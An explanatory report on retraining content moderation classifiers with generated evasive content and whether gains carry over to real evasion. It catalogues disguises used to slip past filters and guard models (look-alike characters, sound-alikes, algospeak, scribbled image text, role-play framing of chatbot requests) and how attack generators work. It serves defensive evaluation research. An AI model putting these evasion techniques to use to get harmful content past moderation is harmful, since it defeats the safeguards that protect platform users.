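# Whether training moderation models on generated evasive content improves detection of real evasion

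## Moderation classifiers, evasive content and generated test cases

Content moderation means checking what people post, send or upload against a set of rules, and removing or restricting whatever breaks them. On large services, software does most of the checking. A moderation model is a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort new ones. It decides whether a post, message, image or prompt breaks a content policy. Social networks run moderation models on user posts, and email providers run them on incoming mail. AI companies run them on their chatbots' inputs and outputs, where they are called guard models.

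Evasive content is policy-breaking content that its author has altered or phrased so that a moderation system will miss it. Real examples are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often write a program that generates many disguised versions of harmful content. They add the versions that their model misses to the training data and train it again. The retrained model then does far better on that program's output, but it is harder to determine whether it also does better on the disguises that people actually use.

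### From a post to a decision

A moderation model usually gives content a score, often between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the content resembles the policy-breaking examples in its training data. The operator chooses a threshold and flags everything that scores above it. What happens to flagged content depends on the service. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, describes a system that automatically removes a video when it has high confidence in a violation, as with clear-cut nudity, and sends other flagged videos to human moderators. The moderators' decisions also help to train later versions of the models. Content that is not flagged goes live.

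The table shows invented counts for 10,000 posts at one setting of the threshold.

| Posts | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plainly worded | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| Harmful, evasive | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Harmless | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |

Recall is the share of harmful posts that the model flags, here 170 of 200, or 85%. The miss rate is the share it misses, 15%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the model flags, here 98 of 9,800, or 1%. Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is harmful (2% here) or both harmful and evasive (0.2%).

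A respectable overall recall can hide poor recall on evasive posts. Here the model catches only 8 of the 20 evasive posts, a recall of 40%. If retraining doubled that to 16, overall recall would rise only from 85% to 89%, so recall on evasive posts has to be measured separately. The developer might also have caught the eight extra posts without retraining, by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. Careful studies therefore report recall at a fixed false positive rate, with the threshold set so that each model flags the same stated share of harmless items.

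Even a 1% false positive rate produces many false alarms on a large platform. Users published more than 42.2 billion videos on TikTok between April and June 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). TikTok removed about 188.3 million of them, and automated systems detected 97.4% of those violations. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless videos would have flagged about 420 million, more than twice the number TikTok removed.

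Meta has moved in the same direction. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that by June 2026 large language models had taken over about half of Meta's review requests from human reviewers, and that the company aimed for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a post for the digital-rights organisation EFF, call automation "the new norm". Mistaken removals are common enough to matter. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of 165 million appealed decisions. This figure does not estimate a false positive rate, because it covers both human and automated decisions and people appeal the decisions they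 think are wrong.

### How people disguise what they write

The simplest disguise is altered spelling. A writer masks a letter ("H*llo"), swaps two letters ("Waether") or puts a space inside a word ("Hell o"). Look-alike characters keep the word's appearance but change its character codes, such as the digit 1 for the letter l, a Greek alpha for an a, or two Vs for a W. Sound-alike spellings keep the pronunciation, as in "Nite" for "Night" or "w8" for "wait". They matter especially in Chinese, where many characters share a pronunciation. These examples come from *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which lists eleven disguises based on a reading of 2,000 real messages in English and Chinese.

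Coded terms replace a word rather than altering its spelling. *Stronger Together* (2025) gives "unalive" for "kill" as an example of algospeak, the vocabulary internet users have developed to evade automated moderation. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) identified thirteen types of such jargon in potentially harmful videos aimed at or featuring teenagers on the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai. Code words are hard for classifiers to detect because, unlike misspellings, they don't look odd, and they may have entered use after the training data was collected. Meta (2026) states that its newer systems can adapt to changing code words, emoji meanings and slang, but its announcement gives no measurements of this.

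Another tactic is to surround harmful content with harmless content. Wang and colleagues give the example of an advertisement inserted into the middle of an ordinary sentence about a basketball player's sore knee. Some harmful content needs no disguise because its author phrases it indirectly. For example, "I haven't had an intelligent conversation with a woman in my whole life" is an insult that contains no insulting words. Whether such a sentence counts as evasive depends on why its author phrased it that way, which a reader can seldom establish.

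The other categories also include text that isn't meant to evade moderation. In *CRYPTEXT*, Le, Ye and colleagues (2023) collected altered spellings from social media and found that some, like "suic1de", serve to avoid censorship, while others, like "democRATs", add a jibe. Both kinds can cause a classifier to make mistakes, but only the first is evasion in the strict sense.

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes a trade-off between how far evasive wording departs from normal usage and how well its intended readers understand it. Small changes leave the text easy to detect. Larger changes make a classifier fail while readers still follow, but beyond some point most readers cannot follow the text either. Real evaders can therefore change their wording only as far as their audience can understand. Even so, *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of gaming communities,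 found some form of variation in nearly 40% of the toxic passages in its sample from the Chinese platform Weibo.

Evasion is best studied in text, but it also occurs elsewhere. TikTok checks uploaded audio for modified copies of clips it has already banned. People may also present a forbidden chatbot request as part of a story or role-play so that the guard model allows it.

### How generators make test cases

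A generator is any automatic procedure that produces evasive test cases. Each test case comes with a label for the decision the moderation model should make, and getting that label right is much of the difficulty. Generators fall into three broad families, which differ in how they label test cases.

The first family applies fixed rewriting rules. Wang and colleagues adapted metamorphic testing, which software engineers use when they can't independently determine the correct output for a new input. The tester specifies how the output should behave when the input changes in a known way. In moderation, a disguised copy of a harmful post that keeps its meaning is also harmful, so the label should stay the same. The program starts from posts that the model already flags, picks out words that are frequent in toxic text and rare in general text, and disguises them by rule. If the model labels the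 disguised copy harmless, the tester has found an error without anyone reading the post. This works only if the rewrite preserves the meaning, so Wang and colleagues had two annotators check 1,100 of their generated sentences.

They use the term "error finding rate" for the share of generated cases that the model fails to flag; researchers who study attacks usually call it the attack success rate. This miss rate covers only disguised versions of posts that the model had caught in plain form, so it isolates the effect of the disguise. It does not estimate the share of harmful posts that the model would miss on a real platform.

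Search attacks repeatedly query the model under test. The program changes a character or a word, keeps the change if the harm score drops, and repeats until the score falls below the threshold. This finds weaknesses that nobody thought to write a rule for, but the many queries make it slow. Two well-known search attacks that Wang and colleagues ran against their own classifier took about 73 and 605 times as long as their rules did. The labels are also less reliable, because a search that optimises only the score can change the text's meaning. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which around 40% of such test cases had changed in meaning, so a developer who kept the old labels for those cases would be training on errors.

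Language models, the newest family, can rewrite a whole passage. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) has one language model rewrite harmful text and a second one revise the rewriting instructions over successive rounds of attack. The resulting strategies included digit sequences, split characters, metaphors and rewrites in the style of official notices. *Harder to Defend* (2026) first makes toxic Chinese text more implicit and then disguises the characters that remain suspicious. Humans check that the result is still understandable and harmful. Such checks matter because a generator could follow its instructions and still produce text that would be useless to an actual evader. The opening instructions in *EvoHarmBench*, for example, ask for text that a person can connect to the original after seeing it, but readers of a real post have no original.

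Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, generated imitations of attacks that people had written to defeat a classifier. For hate speech, they trained a language model to complete each attack from its first half and its correct label. The model could then write new, similar attacks. One version added a small classifier to steer the text towards the intended label as the model wrote it, because examples designed to be hard to classify are also hard to label automatically.

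Generated evasive content varies considerably in how closely it resembles real evasion. Le and colleagues compared the output of TextBugger, a search attack from 2018, with spellings from social media. The program produced what look like typing errors, such as "demorcats" and "rwpublicans", whereas people inserted hyphens ("vac-cine"), repeated letters ("dirrrty") and played on words, often in ways that followed no fixed rule. Such a mismatch between a model's training or test data and the data it encounters in use is called a distribution shift.

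### One cycle of adversarial retraining

Adversarial retraining means adding generated test cases, usually ones the model got wrong, to the training data and training again. In a small experiment, Wang and colleagues took a public set of about 24,800 tweets, used 60% of it to train an abuse classifier on top of BERT (a language model that Google released in 2018), and kept the rest for validation and testing. They ran their generator against this classifier and randomly picked 300 disguised posts that the classifier had passed as harmless. They labelled these posts as toxic, added them to the original training set and trained again with the same settings. When they ran the generator against the new classifier, the miss rate was below 6% for every type of disguise, compared with 12% to 81%, depending on the disguise, before retraining. A developer can repeat the cycle for as long as the generator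 keeps finding errors.

Such a drop has at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned to recognize disguised toxic posts in general, in which case it should also catch more of those that people write. This is called transfer, an improvement learned from generated cases that also appears on real evasive content. Or the model may have overfitted to the generator by learning features peculiar to its output, in which case the gain will disappear on evasion from any other source. Overfitting can happen through a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with harm. For instance, all 300 of the added posts were toxic and oddly written, so a model could score well on similar posts by flagging odd writing. A second round of tests from the same generator cannot distinguish between the two explanations, since the miss rate would be low in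 either case.

### A ladder of tests

A test on other material can distinguish between them. The tests researchers have used can be roughly ordered by how closely they resemble a moderation model's actual use.

1. The same generator. The developer makes fresh cases with the procedure that supplied the training cases. This is the test in the example above.
2. A held-out generator or dataset, meaning a source of test cases from which nothing went into training. The distance can be short, as from one letter-swapping program to another, or long, as from letter swaps to a collection of rewritten prompts.
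3. Attacks written by people. Volunteers or paid workers try to get harmful text past a model. They bring human ingenuity, but they work to instructions and have no audience of their own to reach.
4. Evasive content found online. Researchers gather posts that real users disguised for their own purposes. The way of gathering them affects the result: *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), for example, reviewed the chat histories of players on a gaming platform who had at least seven messages masked by its filter, a procedure that passes over anyone who evaded the filter so well that it rarely masked them.
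5. Live traffic. The model runs on everything that users send, at its true prevalence, and its false alarms fall on real people.
6. Renewed attack after retraining. Evaders meet the retrained model, notice what no longer works and try something else.

A moderation model can do well on a week of live traffic simply because evaders have not yet reacted to it, so that result does not show how well it will detect renewed attacks. Tests on human-written attacks can have the same limitation if the attacks were written against a different model. Sinha and colleagues tested their retrained classifiers on later rounds of human attacks, which is a much stronger test than fresh output from the same generator. But people had written those attacks against other models, and Sinha and colleagues point out that they collected no new attacks against the retrained classifiers.

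The tests are ordered by how closely they resemble real use, not by difficulty. A generator that produces novel evasions may defeat a model more often than ordinary users do, so a retrained model may look worse in the laboratory than it would in service. Success at one level also does not establish success at the next.

Testing a claimed gain therefore requires comparing a moderation model trained with generated cases to the same model trained without them, at the same false positive rate. The question is on which rungs of the ladder anyone has shown that the model trained with generated cases catches more evasive content.

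## Why a gain on generated cases may fail to carry over

A retrained moderation model learns from one collection of posts, the source, and then has to judge another, the target. Machine learning researchers call this problem domain adaptation. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from current users' mail and must then work for a new user, who receives a different mix of mail. In moderation, both collections contain harmless posts, but the disguised harmful posts are generated in the source and written by people in the target.

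### An upper limit on the error in use

Ben-David and colleagues proved that for every model h in a given class of models,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

where ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target examples that h gets wrong, counting misses and false alarms together. (The full statement has one more term, for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

The source error, ε_S, is the part that retraining brings down, and a developer can measure it directly.

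The divergence, d(S, T), measures how far apart the two collections are for this class of models. Any two models in the class disagree at some rate on the source and at some rate on the target. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of models. For example, one model might flag look-alike characters and another might flag abusive meaning. If every generated disguise uses look-alike characters, the two models agree on almost all the generated cases, so the developer cannot tell from a good score on those cases which model they have. The two models often disagree on real posts, where people also use hyphens and puns.

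A developer can estimate a simpler version of this distance by training a classifier to tell source posts from target posts, which doesn't require judging whether any post is harmful. The distance is 2 × (1 − e), where e is the sum of the classifier's error rates on the two collections. If it gets 30% of each collection wrong, the distance is 0.8. If the bound used this distance, it would add half of it, 0.4, to the model's source error. A model with a source error of 3% would then be guaranteed only a target error below 43% plus λ, while tossing a coin gives 50%. The distance actually used in the bound is normally at least as large, so the true guarantee would normally be no stronger.

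The joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single model in the class can achieve. It is large when no one model can do well on both. This could happen if a generator often changed the meaning of posts but kept the label "harmful", since a model that fitted those labels would be wrong about similar real posts. Calculating λ takes labelled examples of real evasion, which the developer is short of. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) lists a term of this kind, which nobody can estimate, among the inevitable parts of such bounds. Choosing a richer class of models can lower λ, because more models are available to fit both collections, but it can also raise the divergence, because more pairs of models are available to disagree.

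The bound is therefore consistent with transfer but does not guarantee it. If retraining cuts the source error from 35% to 3%, the bound on the target error falls by 32 points. The target error itself may fall by more than that, stay the same or rise, as long as it remains within the bound. A high bound is also not evidence that transfer will fail.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, in general, a training method cannot be guaranteed to do better by studying unlabelled real posts. Without labelled examples from the target collection (here, real posts), neither its similarity to the source collection (generated posts) nor the existence of a model that fits both is enough by itself to guarantee success. In one of their examples, source and target points alternate along a line, and every source point has one label while every target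 point has the other. The models can only cut the line at one place, and for them the two collections are almost indistinguishable. Yet the model that fits the source perfectly gets nearly every target point wrong. A developer who has shown that generated posts look like real ones therefore still has to check some labelled real posts.

### How much of real evasion the generator covers

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) studies the worst-case error of image classifiers rather than the average. If the attacker can make only alterations that the defender trained against, the worst-case error on real attacks is no higher than on the training attacks. If the attacker can also make other alterations, the real error is at least as high, and nobody can say how much higher without further assumptions.

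Real evasion will usually fall partly inside and partly outside what a generator produces. If c is the share of real evasion that the generator resembles, then

real miss rate = c × (miss rate on the covered part) + (1 − c) × (miss rate on the rest)

The figures below are invented. Suppose c is 40% and the model misses covered evasion at the same rate as generated cases.

| | Generated cases | Covered 40% | Other 60% | All real evasion |
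|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 70% | 70% | 60% | 64% |
| After, other evasion unchanged | 5% | 5% | 60% | 38% |
| After, other evasion missed more often | 5% | 5% | 75% | 47% |

The miss rate falls from 70% to 5% on the generated test, but only from 64% to 38% on real evasion. That is a worthwhile gain, but more than a third of evasive posts still go undetected. If the model also gets worse on the evasion that the generator doesn't cover, the gain shrinks from 26 points to 17. If the generator resembled only 20% of real evasion, the same changes, including that worsening, would lower the real miss rate only from 62% to 61%, while the result on the generated test would be unchanged. The share c can also drift, since evaders who notice the new model may move to disguises absent from its training data.

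In early machine translation experiments, training on generated typos barely improved the translation of real misspellings in French and worsened it in German. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, trained small translation models on text in which a program had replaced one letter of each word with a neighbouring letter on the keyboard. They tested the models on the same kind of typo and on real misspellings from sources such as Wikipedia's edit histories, using BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale of 0 to 100. For French, the training raised the score on keyboard typos from 4.3 to 29.8, but on real misspellings only from 12.6 to 13.2. For German, the score on real misspellings fell from 9.4 to 4.5. The German model had become worse in general, since its score on scrambled words, which its design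 treats much like clean text, also fell, from 27.5 to 10.0.

### Gains that involve no learning about evasion

The miss rate on generated cases can fall even when the model has learned nothing about evasion, unlike in the coverage example, where it learned something about 40% of real evasion.

A model can do better on generated cases by flagging more posts of every kind. Suppose a training set holds 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless posts, and the developer adds 2,000 generated cases, all harmful. The harmful share rises from 10% to 25%. A classifier learns how common each label is as well as which features go with it, so its scores tend to rise for all posts. If the developer leaves the threshold unchanged, more posts of every kind exceed it, and the model misses fewer generated cases. A test made up only of harmful posts cannot reveal this over-flagging, because a model that flagged everything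 would get a perfect score. The retrained model may also catch more real evasion in use, but so would the old model with a lower threshold.

A high summary score can hide a drop in detection of ordinary malicious content. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) retrained Hidost, a detector of malicious PDF files, on crude simulated attacks. The share of real attack attempts that it withstood rose from 2% to 70%, and its AUC, a measure of accuracy across all thresholds, stayed above 99%. But at false positive rates below 1%, where a deployed detector would have to operate, it caught markedly fewer ordinary malicious files than before.

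Shortcuts, rules that work on the training data but fail elsewhere, are a subtler problem. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could separate them by shape, number of white pixels or position, and it learns position. It does well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes move. Similarly, a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token in the picture, which helped because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

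Suppose a generator puts Greek letters into harmful posts, and nobody puts them into harmless ones. A moderation model can then fit all the added training cases with the rule "a Greek letter inside an English word means harmful." New cases from the generator follow the same pattern, so the model misses almost none of them. In use, however, it passes an insult disguised with hyphens and flags a student society with a Greek letter in its name. When the generator is a language model, the moderation model may rely on a turn of phrase that no human reader would notice. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured shortcuts of this general kind in classifiers of malicious prompts.

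Overfitting to a generator mostly involves learning shortcuts. It differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones from the same source. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the two because an ordinary held-out test exposes memorisation but not shortcuts.

A held-out test can still fail to reveal memorisation if the test set contains near-duplicates of the training cases. Suppose a generator makes 20 disguised versions of each of 500 harmful posts, and the developer randomly assigns 80% of the 10,000 results to training and 20% to testing. A typical test case then has about 15 versions of the same post in the training set. The model can classify it correctly by recognising the wording that the disguise left intact, without having learned anything about disguises that would help with a new post. Tong and colleagues avoided this by making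 their retraining attacks and their test attacks from separate sets of malicious files.

The last source of spurious gain is the way developers choose test cases. They often keep only the cases that the old model got wrong, so its miss rate on the test is 100% and no other model can do worse. Suppose that two copies of a model differ only in the random numbers used in training. Each misses 300 of 1,000 disguised posts, including 240 that both miss. The second copy misses 80% of the 300 posts that the first missed, which looks like a gain of 20 percentage points even though the copies are equally good. The second copy also misses 60 posts that the first caught, but the test leaves those out.

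*Beat the AI* (2020) measures this effect in reading comprehension. People wrote questions about a passage, and the researchers kept only those that a particular model answered wrongly. They then trained the same kind of model again on the same data, changing only its random starting point and the order of the examples. The three kinds of model tested this way gave exactly the right answer to between 12% and 19% of the test questions, so the questions were not all inherently beyond them. BERT scored 37% after training on 10,000 questions that an earlier copy had answered wrongly, against 19% for the copy retrained on the original data. About half of the apparent improvement over zero was therefore due to selecting questions that the first copy got wrong.

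Selection also changes which kinds of cases a test contains. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 language models, one at a time, to filter easy items out of four language-understanding tests. The filtered tests were disproportionately hard for models built on the same base model as the filter, and they over-represented items on which human annotators disagreed. In moderation, a test built from the old model's misses would probably include many borderline posts with doubtful labels. A retrained model could improve on those posts by learning how annotators tend to settle close calls, which has little to do with recognizing disguised content.

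### When crude generated cases can help

Generated cases may still be useful even if they don't resemble real evasion. An evader has to keep some features of the content for it to serve its purpose. If generated cases vary all the other features, even unrealistically, the model may have to rely on the ones an evader must keep.

Tong and colleagues tested this idea on detectors of malicious PDF files. They call a feature "conserved" if changing it alone would break the file's malicious function. In one detector, SL2013, they found eight such features among about 6,000, including one for code that runs when the file opens. They attacked the detector with EvadeML, a program that repeatedly alters a malicious PDF file and checks that it still does harm. The original detector withstood 16% of the attacks. Retraining on crude attacks, which changed the detector's input features without producing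 a file, raised this to 62%. Retraining on crude attacks that left the eight conserved features unchanged raised it to 87%. Retraining on EvadeML's own output gave 96%, and retraining on crude attacks that preserved only the JavaScript-related features among the eight gave 100%. On Hidost, another detector, preserving only the JavaScript-related features gave 53%, compared with 100% for preserving the full set of conserved features.

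Retraining on EvadeML's output was much less effective when Tong and colleagues tested detectors against another attack program, MalGAN. Detectors retrained this way withstood none of MalGAN's attacks in most cases, whereas those trained on crude attacks with conserved features withstood all of them. The more realistic generator produced the narrower defence in this test. These results are only indirect evidence about real evasion, because all the attacks came from researchers' programs or prepared files.

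The conserved features of a text are also harder to identify. For spam, Tong and colleagues suggest the presence of a link or an attachment. For an abusive post, the natural candidate is the meaning, since the intended readers have to understand it, but a classifier has no simple feature for meaning. Dai and colleagues generalize the argument by proving that the extra error on unforeseen attacks is limited by how much those attacks can move the model's internal features. Training that keeps these features steady under known attacks may therefore also help against unknown attacks that affect the features in a related way.

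Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) compared three fields in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* and found that this condition held in some but not others. Training on impossible examples gave complete protection against a realistic attack when detecting network traffic from hijacked computers, but crude examples offered no useful protection when detecting Windows malware. For text, the protection was partial. On a set of offensive tweets, a model's accuracy under an attack that swaps in synonyms was 12%. Training on random-looking letter changes raised it to 19%, and training on synonym swaps raised it to 43%. Training for four times as long on letter changes didn't close the gap. Both shifted the model's internal representation of a tweet in similar directions, but the letter changes reached a smaller region of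 the representation space.

The choice of crude changes also matters. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, tackled the same problem that training on keyboard typos had failed to solve. They trained on a mix of randomly deleted, inserted, replaced and swapped letters. On German test text with as many real misspellings as possible, this raised the BLEU score from 12.5 to 23.3, about halfway back to the original model's 34.2 on clean text. Replacing letters alone gave no improvement. Deletions helped most, perhaps because they change the distances between the remaining letters and so stop the model from relying on exact positions.

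The same training made almost no difference to translations of Reddit posts. Misspellings are not especially common in those posts. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to new words, emoticons and shortenings such as "catho" for "catholique", which are too far from the standard spelling for a few random letter changes to imitate. Code words such as "unalive" pose the same difficulty for a moderation model.

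## Studies that retrain and test with the same generator

Wang and colleagues retrained BERT on 300 disguised tweets from MTTM, a generator they had based on disguises people had used. Because of that basis, good results on these tweets should carry over to real evasion if results on generated cases ever do.

### Eleven rules from 121 messages

Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 2,000 messages from four public collections: English tweets, English spam texts reported by mobile phone users, Chinese comments from the shopping site Taobao, and abusive Chinese posts. Three annotators judged whether each message was toxic and whether its author had deliberately altered it to get past moderation. By majority vote, 1,476 messages were toxic, and 121 of those (8%) were disguised. Wang and colleagues sorted the disguises into eleven types and wrote a rule to reproduce each one.

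The table gives each type's share of the 121 messages, followed by each model's miss rate on abusive posts it had caught in plain form. The researchers tested Google's filter, Perspective, on English and Baidu's and Huawei's filters on Chinese. The last two columns show the BERT classifier before and after retraining.

| Disguise | Share of real disguised messages | Google | Baidu | Huawei | BERT before | BERT after |
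|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-alike word | 36.4% | 73.4% | 26.8% | 77.4% | 62.5% | 3.1% |
| Abbreviation | 15.7% | 83.9% | 22.7% | 63.4% | 76.2% | 2.2% |
| Switch of language | 14.9% | 57.7% | 38.0% | 76.3% | 76.2% | 5.9% |
| Inserted letter | 13.2% (with symbols) | 72.7% | 12.1% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 2.5% |
| Inserted symbol | (see above) | 57.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 56.1% | 2.5% |
| Look-alike character | 12.3% | 19.4% | 28.0% | 75.9% | 71.3% | 0.0% |
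| Masked letter | 7.4% | 50.8% | 19.8% | 50.3% | 43.9% | 2.5% |
| Space inside a word | 6.6% | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.3% | 2.0% |
| Character split in two | 5.0% | 30.9% | 16.3% | 52.7% | 49.5% | 1.4% |
| Swapped letters | 4.1% | 64.3% | 10.2% | 54.8% | 45.6% | 3.0% |
| Harmless context | 2.5% | 41.7% | 24.7% | 0.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% |

The eleventh type, two characters merged into one (such as "m" for "rn"), made up 0.8% and got past none of the filters. When Wang and colleagues combined disguises, BERT's miss rate was 81.4% before retraining and 3.5% after. The filters' miss rates on disguised spam reached 52.2% for Baidu and 82.5% for Huawei.

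The shares are rough estimates. Sound-alikes account for 44 of 121 messages, which is compatible with a true share of about 28% to 45%, and the rarest type appears in only one message. The sample also combines two languages, and combines spam with abuse. The rules were derived from these messages, so they necessarily fit them, and nobody checked how much of a fresh sample they would cover. They don't cover code words such as "unalive" or insults phrased indirectly.

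Baidu's and Huawei's filters caught every abusive post with a space inserted into a word, and nearly all of those with inserted symbols. Wang and colleagues suggest that these products clean the text before classifying it, citing a Baidu patent that describes removing unusual characters. If so, a simple cleaning step handled two types of disguise without retraining. Huawei's filter flagged only 598 of 1,515 abusive posts even in plain form, so disguise was not its main weakness.

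These figures describe products as they were in 2023 or earlier, but the most common disguise remained a problem for newer models. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) cites work from 2024 in which many leading language models had low detection rates for toxic Chinese disguised with sound-alikes and emoji.

### What the retest repeats

The cases used to retest BERT shared nearly everything with the training cases. MTTM disguises only the 20 most characteristic toxic words in each dataset, and several of its rules appear to make the same change each time. For example, a letter has one closest look-alike in the Greek and German alphabets, and a word has one machine translation into Spanish. Such a rule can produce only about 20 disguised words per dataset.

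The 300 added posts could easily have contained most of them, especially since MTTM disguises every target word in a post. BERT may therefore have learned a short list of odd spellings, which would be enough to pass the retest but of little use against anyone who chose a different word or spelling. Wang and colleagues also do not say whether they excluded the posts behind the 300 training cases from the retest, so near-duplicates may also have helped BERT pass.

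A model can do well on this kind of retest and still miss other attacks. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) gives an example from the detection of faked images. After retraining on images altered by one method, five detectors let through at most 0.3% of new attacks made by that method. Attacks made by two other methods still succeeded between 7% and 43% of the time, depending on the detector.

Wang and colleagues could have run a more direct test by trying the retrained model on the 121 real disguised messages, but they report no such result. Only some of the messages would have been suitable, because the model handled English abuse and some of the messages may have been in its training data. Even 40 usable messages would have been informative, however. If the original model had missed 24 of them and the retrained model had missed 4, for example, the difference would be unlikely to be due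 to chance.

The researchers could not retrain the commercial filters, which outsiders can query but not modify. They write that they "believe" retraining would also help those filters, because the underlying models are similar. The results give some reason for caution, since Baidu's and Huawei's filters had quite different weaknesses from BERT's. The abstract of the first author's doctoral thesis, *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wang, 2024), presents improvement of commercial software as an experimental finding, but the relevant chapter contains the same BERT experiment and the same statement of belief.

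### Reweighting by real frequencies

One weakness of the retest is easy to correct. A generator produces as many cases of each type as its developer asks for, while people use some disguises far more than others. The published figures allow an estimate that gives each type its real weight:

weighted miss rate = Σ (fᵢ × mᵢ) ÷ Σ fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of real disguised messages that use type i, and mᵢ is the model's miss rate on generated cases of that type. The shares add up to about 119%, presumably because some messages contain more than one disguise, so the weighted sum has to be divided by 119%. Sound-alikes, for example, get a weight of 36.4 ÷ 118.9, or 31%. Before retraining, the model missed 62.5% of generated sound-alikes, so they contribute 31% × 62.5%, or 19 percentage points, to the overall miss rate.

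If all eleven types are pooled and merged characters are counted as never missed, the miss rate is 63% before retraining and 2.7% after. A plain average over the other ten types gives 56% and 2.3%. Reweighting makes the original model look somewhat worse but hardly affects the retrained one. No mix of the types could raise the retrained model's miss rate above 5.9%, its highest rate for any single type.

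The doubtful part of the calculation is mᵢ. Using it assumes that the model misses real sound-alikes as often as generated ones, but real and generated sound-alikes differ. MTTM replaces an English word with another that sounds similar, such as "dye" for "die". People also write "w8" for "wait", which this rule would not produce. For abbreviations, MTTM keeps the first letters of the target words, so it may shorten a single word to one letter, whereas people tend to use abbreviations their readers already know.

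MTTM may also disguise more of the target words in each post than an evader would. When Wang and colleagues disguised only half of them, the filters caught many more posts.

Two annotators scored the generated sentences 4.12 out of 5 on average for whether real users might write that way, and 4.51 for toxicity. Those scores support the claim that a typical generated case is plausible and still harmful. They can't show that the cases cover the variety within each type, because sentences can all be plausible and still be very similar to one another.

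A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. If the retrained model missed 40% of real sound-alikes rather than 3.1%, and the other figures held, the weighted miss rate would rise from 2.7% to 14%. If, in addition, a fifth of real evasion used code words or other disguises for which there is no rule, and the model missed 60% of those cases both before and after retraining, the overall miss rate would have fallen from 62% to 23%. That would still be a large improvement, but 23% is more than eight times the reweighted estimate of 2.7%.

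The estimate also applies shares from a mixed English and Chinese sample to an English classifier, and sound-alikes may well be less common in English. This is a smaller problem because changing the shares cannot raise the result above 5.9%.

### Text in images, and speech

The same approach works less completely on images. In *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied harmful text posted as images. They collected 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram and two Chinese platforms, and found 240 that were toxic and deliberately disguised. From these they derived 21 rules for a generator called OASIS. The text was scribbled over in 46.3% of the disguised images, put in reverse order in 14.9% and blurred in 14.6%.

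Their own moderation model read the text with Tesseract, an open-source program that recognises characters in images, and then classified it with BERT. They retrained both parts on 1,000 cases that the model had missed. The miss rate, which had ranged from 44% to 100% depending on the disguise, fell to between 4% and 36%. Mirrored text remained the hardest to detect. Weighted by each rule's real frequency, as above, the average miss rate fell from about 81% to 16%.

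The differences within a type of disguise are clearer in OASIS than in MTTM. To imitate scribbling, by far the most common disguise, OASIS lays a prepared scribble over the text and resizes it to fit. Real scribbles vary from person to person, so a model that has learned to read text under this one may not be able to read it under others. OASIS also rotates every image by 45 degrees, although Wang and colleagues give 90 and 180 degrees as examples of rotation. Real users would probably prefer those angles, since they are easy to undo on a phone.

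This study also included 150 real hateful, pornographic or advertising images from the internet, and five commercial filters caught 97.8% of them on average. The researchers used these images only to confirm that the filters worked, not to test the retrained model, and they do not describe the images as disguised. The result shows that a filter can miss up to 100% of some generated types and still catch nearly all of an ordinary sample.

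In *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, a later study of speech, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) derived 14 rules for altering audio from a set of 2,000 clips. The rules include changing speed or pitch and adding echo or stuttering. They used clips generated with these rules to retrain a voice moderation model published by the gaming platform Roblox, and the model's miss rate on further generated clips fell to nearly zero.

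Unlike the 300 tweets added to BERT's training data, their generated clips included harmless speech altered in the same ways as the harmful speech, so a model can't do well on them just by flagging anything with an echo. The researchers report a slight fall in accuracy on harmless clips. The test clips came from the same generator as the training clips, so the study doesn't measure the gain on real evasion.

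### What the repair costs

Retraining and testing with the same generator answers the narrower question of whether a model can learn to catch these cases and what it loses in the process. The model may fail to learn them because it is too simple or because the new labels conflict with the old ones. If it still missed many familiar disguises after retraining, there would be little point in testing it on unfamiliar ones. MTTM shows that BERT can learn to catch familiar disguises, and that 300 examples were enough.

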